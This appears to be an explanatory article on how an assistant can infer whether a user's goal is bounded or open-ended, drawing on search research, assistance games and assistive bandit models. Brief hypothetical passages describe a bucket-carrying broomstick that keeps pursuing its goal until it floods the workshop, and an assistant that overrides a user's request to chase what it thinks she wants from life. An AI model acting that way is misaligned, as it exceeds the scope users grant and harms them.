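# Inferring Whether a User's Goal Is Open-Ended or Bounded

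## What makes a user's goal open-ended or bounded

A language model assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. It uses a language model, which learned from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Its developer then trained the model further to do what people ask. Many assistants can also edit files, run code or search the web for a user. Some users want a definite result, while others are exploring and could not yet say what would count as finished. An assistant must infer which kind of user it has from their words and actions alone, and a reply that suits one kind can waste the other's time.

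Suppose Dana and Luis each send the message "help me with a personal essay about a hard lesson". Dana has to upload 500 words to a scholarship form by noon. Luis wants to write about a bad year and does not know what the essay should be.

For Dana, a good reply asks in one line what the lesson was and how long the essay should be, then delivers a complete draft. If the assistant sends her four contrasting openings and asks which one feels true, she spends the morning choosing when she would have accepted any, and she may miss the deadline. Luis gains most from those openings, which might include a dry one, a confessional one, and perhaps one that tells the story from the other person's side. Reading them helps him find out what he wants. If he gets a polished 500-word draft, he may settle for it simply because he has it, or start correcting it without a clear idea of what is wrong.

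The essay request comes from *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which describes how such a conversation fails. The user receives a full essay in a neutral, formal tone, feels that it is not right and asks for a "unique" tone. The assistant asks what type of unique tone, and the user has no answer. The next draft is too emotional and the one after it too distant. The user recognises the goal only several turns later, an emotionally restrained narrative that still reveals something personal. The paper also cites earlier research on fixation, the trouble people have moving away from a complete, polished result once they have seen one.

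Dana has a bounded goal because she could say, before work starts, what would count as done. That test is her completion condition. A goal is open-ended when it has no completion condition. The user may still be forming one, as Luis is, or the activity may have no natural end, as when someone chats in Spanish every evening for practice.

### Completion, intent and scope

People can easily confuse whether a goal has a completion condition with whether the user has formed the intent, or with how much the request allows the assistant to do.

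A user's intent can be unstated or unformed. Dana may want a plain tone but not have mentioned it, which is an unstated intent because she could say so if asked. Luis's intent about tone is unformed because he does not yet know what he wants. Asking "what kind of tone do you want?" works for Dana but not for Luis because, as Kim and colleagues put it, "there is nothing to surface". *How Do Children Find Information on Different Types of Tasks?* (Hirsh, 1997) traces this idea to Nicholas Belkin's 1980 account of "anomalous states of knowledge", in which a searcher must find words for a need that may not be fully formulated yet.

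"Unformed" covers two situations that are hard for an observer to tell apart. Luis may lean towards restraint without knowing it, and discover this when he sees a restrained draft. Or he may have no leaning and construct one from whatever the assistant shows him. Kim and colleagues model only discovery, and acknowledge that construction would give the assistant more influence over what the user ends up wanting.

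Scope is the range of actions and changes that the request permits. If Dana asks for a spelling check and the assistant rewrites her ending, it has exceeded the scope, even though her goal is clearly bounded.

The three properties vary independently, as these invented requests show.

| Request | Completion condition | Intent | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Move all 400 files to the new version of the language. Every existing test must still pass." | Yes | Formed | Wide: the whole program |
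| "Why does this function return an empty list?" | Yes: a correct explanation | Formed | Narrow: an answer, no edits |
| "I need 500 words for this form by noon. Any hard lesson will do." | Yes | Partly unformed: no lesson or tone yet | One new text |
| "This paragraph feels wrong. Try something, but leave the rest alone." | Not yet | Unformed | Narrow: one paragraph |
| "Chat with me in Spanish in the evenings." | None: no natural end | Formed | Conversation only |
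| "My website needs a new look. No idea what. Try anything." | Not yet | Unformed | Wide: the whole site |

Moving 400 files may take days, but the goal is still bounded because everyone can tell when the tests pass. An assistant that treats this long job as exploration will keep stopping to offer options nobody needs. The request about the paragraph is very vague, yet it permits very little, and an assistant will rewrite the whole essay if it mistakes vagueness for permission. The essay on "any hard lesson" is harder to classify. Its writer has a clear endpoint but almost no idea of the content, so suggesting a couple of topics might help, provided that a draft follows soon.

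### Closed tasks, lookup and exploratory search

Librarians have long distinguished known-item search, in which a reader has a particular book in mind, from searching by subject. Marchionini (1989), in *Information-seeking strategies of novices using a full-text electronic encyclopedia*, tested a similar contrast with 28 third and fourth graders and 24 sixth graders. Each child searched a CD-ROM encyclopedia twice, once for a closed task and once for an open one. The closed task, as Hirsh describes it, was to find the date speed skating entered the Olympics. The open task was to find information on women space travellers, a topic with many possible answers. The children succeeded equally often on both, but the open task took more time and more moves.

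"Open" in that experiment meant that many answers would do, not that the child had no way of knowing when to stop. Later studies kept this ambiguity. *Analyzing the interaction patterns in a faceted search interface* (Niu and Hemminger, 2015) describes an open-ended task as finding three items on a topic, such as three science fiction books published after 2000 with stories about robots, although that task clearly ends when the third item is found. *Understanding tourists' collaborative information retrieval behavior to inform design* (Arif, Du and Lee, 2015) calls it a "complex exploratory search task" to find a room near a beach, with no rain forecast, temperatures between 20 and 30 degrees and a price below a set limit such as 100 Australian dollars a night, although this is a bounded goal with several conditions.

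*Exploratory Search* (Marchionini, 2006) sorts search into lookup, learning and investigation, the division that most later work cites. Lookup returns discrete, well-structured things such as a number, a name or a specific file, and it includes known-item search. Learning takes several rounds of searching, and the searcher has to read, compare and interpret. Investigation can take a very long time and aims at analysis, synthesis and evaluation; it may also aim to find gaps in what people know. Marchionini groups learning and investigation as exploratory search. The article's diagram shows all three overlapping, because people do lookups in the middle of learning. For example, Luis might ask for a synonym halfway through his essay, and that request has an obvious end.

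*A Survey of Definitions and Models of Exploratory Search* (Palagi, Gandon and colleagues, 2017) classifies searches by whether the goal is precise or open-ended and, separately, by whether the search is simple or complex. A precise goal that needs a complex search counts as "borderline lookup", which is where the 400 files would fit. The paper's example of exploration is a woman who wants to know more about Senegal but cannot say what kind of information she wants. She might never finish. She may stop when she has enough for some other purpose or runs out of time, and return to the subject months later.

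Researchers still disagree about what "exploratory" means. Medlar, Kotkov and Głowacka (2023), in *Unexplored Frontiers*, reviewed 231 publications and found the definitions broad. Experimenters tend to define the term indirectly, through features of the tasks they expect to provoke exploration: an underspecified description, an uncertain searcher, several target items, or difficulty. Medlar and colleagues also cite the view that the field does not need the distinction, since existing models of information seeking already cover the behaviour. Soufan, Ruthven and Azzopardi (2022), in *Searching the Literature*, also see "little consensus", and note that many authors define exploratory search as whatever is not lookup. The blog The Noisy Channel counts a search as non-exploratory only if the searcher knows exactly what they want, knows exactly how to ask for it, and expects either to get it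 or to learn that it is unavailable. By that definition, almost everything else that people call search is exploratory to some extent. Exploratory search may itself be too varied for one label. *Characterising exploratory search tasks* (2025), which surveyed searchers in healthcare, artificial intelligence and integrated circuits, found that learning and investigation differed on 14 of 16 attributes.

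Even so, researchers still use the two-way split. *Evolving Paradigms in Task-Based Search and Learning* (2025), which compares a traditional search engine with a conversational one, starts from the distinction between lookup and exploratory search. Orland Hoeber applied the split directly to AI in a talk that Liu, Hoeber and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Report on CHIIR 2026 Workshop on Generative AI and Academic Search (GAI&AS)*. Hoeber argued that generated answers work well for academic searchers with clear end goals, while ambiguous or open-ended tasks need an active searcher because the value lies in what that person learns while searching. This is an expert's opinion rather than an experimental result, but it closely matches the case of Luis.

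Newer classifications do not always help. *The New Shape of Search* (2026) describes a recent scheme that sorts requests to both search engines and chatbots into knowledge-seeking, guidance-seeking and output-seeking. Dana and Luis both want an essay, so the scheme would probably class both requests as output-seeking.

The completion condition avoids much of this dispute because it depends only on whether the user could say in advance what would count as done, not on how hard the task is, how many answers would do or how much the user knows about the subject. Its drawback is that the answer is in the user's mind.

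### Why the assistant has to infer the goal

How clearly people word a request is a poor guide to whether their goal is bounded. One of Niu and Hemminger's search tasks was to find a programming book published in 2009 whose author's name starts with "Vas". The description is vague, but only one book is correct. "Tell me about the history of Senegal" is clearly worded but has no definite endpoint. Marchionini's scheme for describing search tasks has separate entries for the type of goal, the specificity of the wording and the constraints on the task.

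Asking the user helps when the intent is unstated. It helps less with someone like Luis, who may say "just write it" because he has nothing more specific to say. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that in natural conversation nobody can observe which intents a user has formed, so they trained their assistant with a simulated user, a language model given fixed intents beforehand.

Value learning means working out what a person wants from what they say, do and choose. Researchers often express the result as a reward function, a rule that scores each outcome or action, with higher scores for what the person would prefer. Dana's would score a finished draft at eleven o'clock far above a set of sketches, and Luis's might do the opposite this morning. Developers also write reward functions to train models. In *DiscoverLLM*, a reply earns one point for each further requirement it helps the simulated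 user discover, and loses up to one point if it is too long. An assistance game is a mathematical model of an assistant learning what a person wants. The two share one reward, but the assistant does not observe what that reward depends on.

Goal inference is the part of value learning that matters most here. It estimates which goal best explains a person's words and actions, usually as probabilities over the possible goals. The estimate before a piece of evidence arrives is the prior probability, and the estimate afterwards is the posterior probability. Bayes' rule connects them:

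P(bounded | evidence) = P(evidence | bounded) × P(bounded) / P(evidence)

As an invented example, suppose that 60 of every 100 people who ask for help with a personal essay have a bounded goal, so the prior is 60%. If users with bounded and open-ended goals are equally likely to type Dana's ten words, the posterior is still 60%. Then the user adds, "it has to fit a 500-word box". Suppose that 30% of users with a bounded goal would mention a word limit, against 5% of those with an open-ended goal. Then 18 of the 60 people with a bounded goal would mention one, as would 2 of the 40 with an open-ended goal. Since 18 of those 20 people have a bounded goal, the posterior rises to 90%.

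The arithmetic depends on guesses about which users say what, and plausible clues can mislead. A deadline, for example, is weaker evidence of a bounded goal than it looks, because people doing open-ended work have deadlines too. Soufan and colleagues asked 368 people about a literature review they had carried out, and 145 strongly agreed that it was exploratory. On a five-point scale of agreement, those 145 averaged 3.62 for having stopped because of a deadline or other tasks, and 3.03 for having stopped because they had found everything they were looking for. From "by noon", the assistant can learn when the work must stop, but less about whether the user knows what the result should be.

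The goal can also change during the work. According to Medlar and colleagues' summary of their account of exploratory search, Ryen White and Resa Roth describe exploratory browsing giving way to focused searching as the searcher's uncertainty falls. Luis may see a restrained opening on the fourth turn and decide that he wants an 800-word essay for his sister built from it. From then on his goal is bounded, and an assistant that keeps offering him new openings is relying on an outdated estimate of what he wants.

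## Stating the problem as an assistance game

In an assistance game, the human and the assistant share a reward that depends on the human's goal. Only the human knows that goal, so the assistant does well only by inferring it and helping with it.

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) defined an early version of the assistance game, the hidden-goal Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a standard model of sequential decisions. At each step an agent sees the state of the world, chooses an action and collects a reward, and the next state depends only on the current state and that action. In the hidden-goal version, a person works towards a goal while an assistant watches and takes turns acting, without seeing the goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made the person a second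 player who can choose actions to inform the assistant. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour. Researchers now use "assistance game" for both versions.

### The parts of the game

Dana's request for a 500-word essay by noon fits the definition as follows.

| Part | Symbol | In Dana's case |
|---|---|---|
| States | S | The conversation so far, the current draft and the time |
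| The human's actions | Aᴴ | Sending a message, editing the draft, leaving |
| The assistant's actions | Aᴿ | Asking, drafting, offering openings, doing nothing |
| Transition probabilities | T | How the draft and the conversation change after each action |
| Reward parameter | θ, from a set Θ | What Dana wants: 500 words, a plain tone, before noon |
| Shared reward | R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | A high score for a finished draft at eleven, a low one for sketches |
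| Starting distribution | P₀ | How common each goal is among people who send this message |
| Discount factor | γ, from 0 to 1 | How much less a reward counts for each step of delay |

At the start of the game, a starting state and a value of θ are drawn at random from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the human sees θ. At every step, both players see the state, act, observe each other's action and receive the same reward.

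A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The human's policy, πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ), can depend on θ. The assistant's policy, πᴿ(aᴿ | h), can depend only on the history h of states and actions so far. If Dana and Luis have typed the same words and done the same things, the assistant has to treat them alike. The two players try to maximise the expected total of their discounted rewards:

J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ) ], summed over the steps t = 1, 2, 3 and so on

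Because the human and the assistant share the reward, the human benefits from teaching and the assistant from learning, even though the reward has no term for either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person who can make two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot that can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, they would make two paperclips. If the robot infers from this that they prefer paperclips, it makes 90, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each and the robot infers that they are nearly indifferent, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each lowers the value of the person's own work by 0.04 but raises the value of the robot's by 3.2.

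Suppose a developer fixes the human's policy, perhaps by fitting a model to records of real users. The human then becomes part of the assistant's environment, which, given θ, responds to each action with known probabilities. The assistant is now the only decision-maker and cannot see part of the state, so its problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, credit this general result to a 2020 paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues. Fern and colleagues describe the problem as a collection of ordinary decision problems, one per goal. The assistant does not know which of these it faces, and the user's actions are its evidence.

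Planning in a POMDP means weighing an action's immediate reward against the information it provides for later actions. Asking Dana a question brings no immediate reward, but her answer may improve the next draft. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the players can play optimally using only the current state and the assistant's belief, which is its posterior probabilities over the values of θ. The assistant can therefore reduce the evidence in twenty messages to a set of probabilities without losing anything it needs.

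Computing the best policy is still hard. Fern and colleagues proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. Their proof relies on unusual cases where the user's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces the computation needed by an exponential factor, relying on the human's full knowledge of θ.

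### Rewards for bounded and open-ended goals

Most assistance games contain only bounded goals. Fern and colleagues' examples are cooking a dish and opening a folder, and an episode ends when either player's action reaches the goal, although their definition allows other rewards. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts the game to language model assistants. It gives the goal reward only when the interaction ends, and either side can end it.

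θ must specify both the kind of goal, bounded or open-ended, and its content. A bounded goal gives a reward once, when the work first meets the completion condition, while an open-ended goal gives a reward for each new result. In both cases, every step incurs a penalty for effort.

Suppose that each step reduces the total reward by 1 and that completing a bounded goal adds 10. If the work takes three steps, the total is 7. A fourth step would lower it to 6 and a fifth to 5, so the best plan is to stop after three. Now suppose the goal is open-ended and every step produces a new result worth 3. Each step then adds a net 2, so the best plan is to continue. Without discounting, the total grows without limit. With a discount factor of 0.9, an endless series of such steps is worth 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20 at the start.

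A constant reward of 3 is unrealistic, since Luis's tenth opening will probably repeat something from the first nine. If the rewards shrink as results become less new, an open-ended activity also reaches a point where the next result is not worth the effort. Unlike with a bounded goal, nobody could have described that point beforehand. This reward function suits evening conversations in Spanish better than Luis's case, because he does not yet know the content of his goal and so cannot see all of θ.

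### Limited requests and unlimited objectives

Rewarding a system only once for reaching its goal does not guarantee that it will stop. In *Task (AI goal)*, a page on the online reference work Arbital, the AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why, using a Disney cartoon in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broomstick assigns a value of 1 to any outcome in which the cauldron is at least 90% full by one o'clock, and 0 to any other. The goal has a place, a deadline and a maximum value. But the broomstick maximises expected value, and it can never be certain that the cauldron is full, because its camera or memory may be faulty. Another bucket always makes it slightly more likely that the cauldron is full, so the broomstick keeps pouring until the workshop floods.

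The same thing can happen with Dana's essay. Suppose the assistant is 99% sure that a draft meets her condition, and another revision would raise this to 99.5%. If the reward for meeting the condition is 10, the revision gains 0.05. With a penalty of 1 per step, the assistant should stop, but with no penalty it should keep revising until noon. Representing a bounded goal therefore depends largely on the penalty for effort. This penalty has to include what Dana loses by waiting and rereading, which a designer could easily leave out because revising takes the assistant little effort.

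Yudkowsky's remedy is satisficing, in which the broomstick accepts any plan with an expected value of at least 0.95, carries it out and then stops. This removes the reason for endless effort but does not rule out a flood, since the cauldron would also be full in a flooded workshop. The system needs separate limits on side effects, much as Dana's assistant needs to respect the scope of her request as well as her completion condition.

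*Task AGI* applies the idea to a whole artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. A task-directed system follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with a bounded amount of effort and resources. It can ask the user questions before and during the work, and it needs only enough power for the task. Yudkowsky contrasts it with a "Sovereign", which pursues long-term goals on its own. The main disadvantage of a task-directed system is a continuing moral hazard, because users choose the orders and may be tempted to misuse it.

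An assistant of this type could still serve an open-ended goal as a series of bounded tasks, with the user deciding what comes next. For example, it would hold tonight's Spanish conversation and end it when the user leaves, without adopting "improve this person's Spanish" as an objective to pursue by every available means.

In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* on Arbital, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, asks how much a system should try to learn about what a person wants. Ambitious value learning tries to learn the person's preferences over very long-term outcomes. A system that had learned them could keep pursuing the person's goals after their death, and its subgoals over months and years might be very different from theirs. Narrow value learning tries to learn what the person is trying to do now and the values that guide it, such as making an appointment for Tuesday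 without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without causing new ones.

On the ambitious approach, the assistant treats Dana's request as evidence about what she wants from life. It might conclude that she should apply for a different scholarship, and spend the morning on that. On the narrow approach, it writes the essay and perhaps points out a mistake that she would recognise as one. Christiano expects ambitious learning to be very hard, partly because people may have no single, consistent answer to what they want. He also doubts whether narrow learning is enough in the long run, when machines can make far better long-term plans than people.

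A narrow value learner can learn open-ended goals. Christiano's examples of goals it might learn include "better understanding the world and what I want", which has no obvious end. Helping Luis compare openings is narrow value learning for an open-ended goal. Deciding for him what his bad year meant would be closer to ambitious value learning.

### When behaviour reveals the kind of goal

An assistant can infer whether a user's goal is open-ended or bounded only if the two kinds of goal lead the user to behave differently. Suppose the assistant starts with even odds, and the user asks for a list of topics, picks one and asks for a draft. If users with either kind of goal are equally likely to take each step, Bayes' rule multiplies both sides of the odds by the same number, so the probability stays at 0.5 however many such steps the assistant observes.

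Then the draft arrives. Suppose that a user with a bounded goal asks for something further with probability 0.1, and one with an open-ended goal with probability 0.8. If the user continues:

P(open-ended | continues) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.89

If the user stops instead:

P(bounded | stops) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.82

Continuing is the stronger evidence because it multiplies the odds of an open-ended goal by 8, while stopping multiplies the odds of a bounded goal by 4.5. Either observation can still leave the goal uncertain. In the earlier example, a 500-word limit raised the probability of a bounded goal to 90%. If that user continues, the probability of an open-ended goal rises from 10% to only 47%.

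The calculation also assumes that the draft was good enough to end the work. Suppose instead that half of all drafts fail, and that users with a bounded goal always continue after a failure. Their overall chance of continuing is then 0.55, so seeing a user continue raises the probability that the goal is open-ended from 0.5 to only 0.59. An assistant that writes poor drafts will find it hard to tell exploring users from dissatisfied ones.

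Stopping has a different drawback. By the time the assistant learns from it that the goal was bounded, nothing is left to do for that user. This resembles the cases behind Fern and colleagues' hardness proof, in which the evidence comes too late to use. The evidence can still improve the prior for later users.

The probabilities have to come from a model of the human, and a poor model can make a user's decision to continue look less informative than it is. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) cites earlier work which found that simulated users made by prompting an assistant model rarely end a conversation. If a developer took the numbers from such a simulator, users with bounded goals might appear to continue with probability 0.7 instead of 0.1. Seeing a user continue would then raise the probability of an open-ended goal only to 0.53.

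### Resolving the goal in one step

So far the user has acted only to get the work done. A user who also considers how the assistant will interpret an action can reveal more about the goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, work out when this lets the assistant identify the goal in a single step.

In their example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to build one of two Tetris shapes. The person's first block is the same for both shapes, so the robot learns nothing from it. The robot then puts a block on top. Shape A now needs two blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Someone who wants A will place the next block at the side, but someone who wants B and thinks only about building could place it in either position.

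If the robot expects such a person, it predicts a side block every time for A and half the time for B, so seeing one only doubles the odds of A. If the robot began with a 20% belief in A, the odds rise from 1:4 to 1:2, or 33%. The robot still thinks B is more likely and finishes B. A block on top would only have confirmed B. Whenever the robot's initial belief in A is below a third, a person who wants A cannot stop it from building the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling, and the robot cannot raise it by assuming the person is more rational.

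Their alternative robot assumes the person chooses actions in order to be understood. Someone who wants B does better to place a block on top, because even a simple robot will then be certain of B, whereas a side block would leave it unsure. The alternative robot therefore treats a side block as evidence for A. As the assumed person approaches perfect rationality, the robot's belief in A after a side block approaches 100%, whatever its starting belief.

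One round of this reasoning gives both players optimal policies if the game is "action-separable", meaning that each goal has at least one action that signals only that goal, and the person loses nothing on the task by using it. The computing time grows only in proportion to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions available to each player.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac support the method with proofs and calculations on the two-shape example, with no human participants. They leave for later work the case where one action suits several goals and so only narrows them down. They acknowledge a concern that this type of robot may be more sensitive to errors in its model of the person, such as assuming that someone means to teach when they do not. They reply that the robot still responds more to what the person does, and so gives the person more control over the result.

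Language often lets users signal their goals with little effort. Dana could add "one draft is all I need" to her first message, which would let the assistant distinguish her from Luis before the three uninformative steps. But if she left this out, an assistant that expected every user with a bounded goal to say so would wrongly infer that she was exploring, when she may have just been in a hurry.

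### AssistanceZero and very large sets of goals

Before AssistanceZero, researchers had mostly solved assistance games with around ten or fewer goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A human and an assistant build a house together in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions with ten types of block, including air. The reward parameter is the finished house, which the human sees as a transparent blueprint and the assistant does not see. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1, and each incorrect one loses 1.

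The researchers first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that learns by trial and error from rewards. It could build a house when given the plan, but it learned to build almost nothing when the plan was hidden. Early in training, most of its guesses were wrong and lost points. Even with extra help during training, the best PPO assistant built only 7% of the house.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by simulating possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero can simulate them because it is given the rules, which determine what each move does and who has won. An assistant isn't given the human's next action or the correct blocks, so a neural network in AssistanceZero predicts both. For the blocks, it outputs a probability for each type at each position. The same network also suggests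 promising actions and estimates how much reward will follow. AssistanceZero uses these predictions to search ahead, then trains the network on the results.

Paired with the same simulated human as PPO, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and cut the human's actions from 200 to 158. The choice of simulated human also mattered. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses, sometimes with an expert helper, and compared eight models of human behaviour. Models that acted purely to maximise reward predicted people's actions badly and built much faster than real people, while models that only imitated people built too slowly. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation with planning.

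They then tested the assistant with real people. Each participant built the same house five times. The first was for practice, and the other four were, in random order, alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert, and with a human expert. Participants rated helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They also noticed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it would often remove the others.

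An assistant can be useful before it knows much about the user's goal. Digging a foundation helps with almost any house, but adding the final decorations requires details of the plan. Similarly, an assistant loses little by not yet knowing whether a goal is bounded or open-ended, as long as both call for the same help. With the essay, the difference matters from the first reply, because Dana needs a draft and Luis needs openings to compare.

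All 10⁴⁰⁰ goals in this game are bounded. Each house has a blueprint, and once the building matches it, every further change to a block loses a point. AssistanceZero therefore has to infer which house the person wants, but not whether they have one in mind.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose a similar game for training language models. The two players would act by sending messages. A second language model would play the user, and a third would judge whether the assistant had completed a described task by the end of the conversation. This would reward the assistant for asking questions when the task was unclear. To include someone like Luis, a developer would also have to write descriptions of open-ended goals and decide how the judge should score the assistant on them.

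### Goals that change during the interaction

In the games of Fern, Hadfield-Menell, Laidlaw, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, the human knows the goal from the start and keeps it throughout an episode. Other researchers let the goal change. In *I've Changed My Mind* (2025), a robot guides a pedestrian who may switch destination on the way. The robot treats some unexpected actions as evidence of a switch and updates its belief, but it starts with a complete list of possible goals.

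Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, do without a complete list of goals. A person steers a robot arm with a joystick while a language model proposes goals that fit the scene. After the person opens the oven, for example, the model might add "put food in the oven". The system weights each proposal and raises the weights of those that match the person's movements. If the movements match none of the proposals, the robot returns full control to the person. In a study with 12 participants, people spent less time steering and were more satisfied than with existing methods. "Open-ended" here describes the list of goals. Each goal, such as opening the oven, still has a completion condition, and the person is assumed to know which goal they are pursuing.

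*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), covers games in which the human's preference can change every round. The human sees the current preference and acts, and the assistant sees only that action before responding. Over many rounds, the average reward from their algorithms is guaranteed to approach at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of policies would earn. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are the same.

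That guarantee requires the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on learning to assist when preferences can depend on earlier rounds. Luis's do, because he decides he wants a restrained essay after the assistant shows him a restrained opening.

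## Modelling a user who is still learning what they want

In the assistance games described so far, the human knows the goal. Luis doesn't yet know which tone suits the essay and can find out only by reading drafts. Until he knows, his requests are partly experiments, and an assistant that treats them as settled preferences will draw the wrong conclusions about what he wants.

Most methods of inferring preferences assume that people usually choose what they already prefer and occasionally make a mistake. If Luis asks for three emotional openings and one restrained one, such a method infers that he probably prefers emotional writing. This works when the mistakes are independent, because they average out as choices accumulate. But they may never average out if the user is still learning what he likes. If the one restrained opening happened to be badly written, Luis may avoid that tone for good,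 and every later request will look like further evidence that he dislikes it.

### The assistive multi-armed bandit

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) modelled this situation in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*. In the standard multi-armed bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among several options, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. Each option gives a random reward, and the player does not know each option's average reward. The player has to balance exploring (trying options to learn about them) against exploiting (choosing the one that looks best so far).

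In the assistive version, the human starts each round by asking for an option, based on the rewards so far. The assistant then picks an option, which may not be the one the human asked for. The human sees what the assistant picked and receives the reward. The assistant sees the requests and its own picks, but never the rewards.

For Luis, the options are tones for the opening, and the reward is how much he likes what he reads. He might ask for an emotional opening, get a dry one and find that he likes it. The assistant can learn this only from what he asks for next.

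The two players try to minimise regret, the reward they lose by not picking the best option every time:

R(T) = Σ (μ* − μₖ) Nₖ(T), summed over the options k

Here μₖ is the average reward of option k, μ* is the highest average, and Nₖ(T) is the number of times the assistant has picked option k by round T. The pair is "consistent" if its average regret per round falls to zero in the long run.

### Copying the user's most frequent choice

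Chan and colleagues first consider a user who knows the averages and asks for the best option more often than any other, with random mistakes. The assistant can simply pick whatever the user has asked for most often. The chance that a worse option leads the count shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so the expected losses add up to a finite total however long the two continue:

E[R(T)] ≤ Σ (μ* − μᵢ) / (√f* − √fᵢ)², summed over the worse options i

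In this bound, f* and fᵢ are the shares of requests that go to the best option and to option i. Suppose two options have average rewards of 0.7 and 0.5, and the user asks for the better one 90% of the time. The bound for the whole interaction is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. If the user asks for the better one only 60% of the time, the bound rises to about 10 but stays finite. In an ordinary bandit, by contrast, every strategy has some problems on which its regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. The assistive bandit is at least as hard, since the assistant has no more information about the rewards than an ordinary player.

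The same copying assistant can fail forever with a user who is learning. Suppose Luis knows that a neutral opening is worth 0.5 to him. A restrained opening is worth 1 when it works and 0 when it doesn't. It works 70% of the time, so its average value is 0.7, but he does not know this. Suppose also that Luis is greedy, meaning that after a first try he always asks for whichever tone has the best average so far.

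The user tries a restrained opening once, and with probability 0.3 it scores 0. That leaves its average at 0, so he asks only for neutral openings afterwards. He learns nothing about restrained openings from reading neutral ones, so he never changes his mind. The assistant counts his requests, breaks ties in favour of the latest one, and writes neutral openings too. Each neutral opening loses an average of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 compared with a restrained one. Since the first try fails 30% of the time, the average loss is at least 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 per round, or about 60 over 1,000 rounds.

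The true figure can be higher because Luis may also give up after a longer run of bad luck. Without an assistant, he would abandon restrained openings as soon as failures outnumbered successes. This eventually happens with probability 3/7, so the long-run loss is about 0.086 per round.

The assistant can prevent this by occasionally writing a restrained opening that Luis did not ask for. Suppose it does so in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. By round 10,000 it has done this 100 times, or in 1% of rounds. Luis's average for restrained openings approaches 0.7, he starts asking for them, and eventually they become his most frequent request. Chan and colleagues prove that a schedule like this makes the pair consistent whenever the user asks most often for the option with the best average so far. Nobody will read 10,000 openings, so the guarantee matters little for an essay. Still, one early rejection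 from a user like Luis is weak evidence of what he prefers, and offering the tone again has little downside.

### Users who learn badly but communicate well

A person who learns well alone is not always the easiest to assist. Chan and colleagues show this with a strategy called win-stay-lose-shift, where every reward is 0 or 1. The user asks for the same option again after a 1 and switches to another at random after a 0.

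Staying with an option after a success and switching after a failure is a poor way to learn. If two options give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.5, the user leaves the better one after 30% of tries and the worse one after 50%. In the long run they spend 37.5% of rounds on the worse option and average 0.075 less reward per round than if they always chose the better one, however much experience they have.

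This user is ideal for the assistant, however, because the assistant can work out every reward from their requests. If it picked a restrained opening and the user asks for another, the reward was 1, and if the user asks for something else, it was 0. The assistant can then follow the best known strategy for an ordinary bandit instead of treating the requests as advice, and the pair achieves the lowest regret possible in that problem.

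Chan and colleagues also prove that if there are N options and the assistant picks a wrong one with probability at most f, the user's requests must carry at least (1 − f) log₂ N − 1 bits of information about which option is best. With 16 tones and a 10% chance of error, that is 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6 bits. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so the assistant would need at least three answers.

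The model leaves out ordinary language, which lets a user report a reward directly. Luis can write "closer, but too cold", which tells the assistant something about the reward as well as his next request. If he just asks for another version, as many users do, the bandit model describes his case quite well.

### Explore, observe, then exploit

The researchers tested these ideas on simulated users who had four options and 50 rounds. They trained a neural network to assist each of five learning strategies and measured regret over 100,000 runs. With assistance, the win-stay-lose-shift user had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best strategy without assistance. Across variants of the strategies, users whose first five requests carried more information about the best option tended to have lower regret with assistance (correlation of −0.82).

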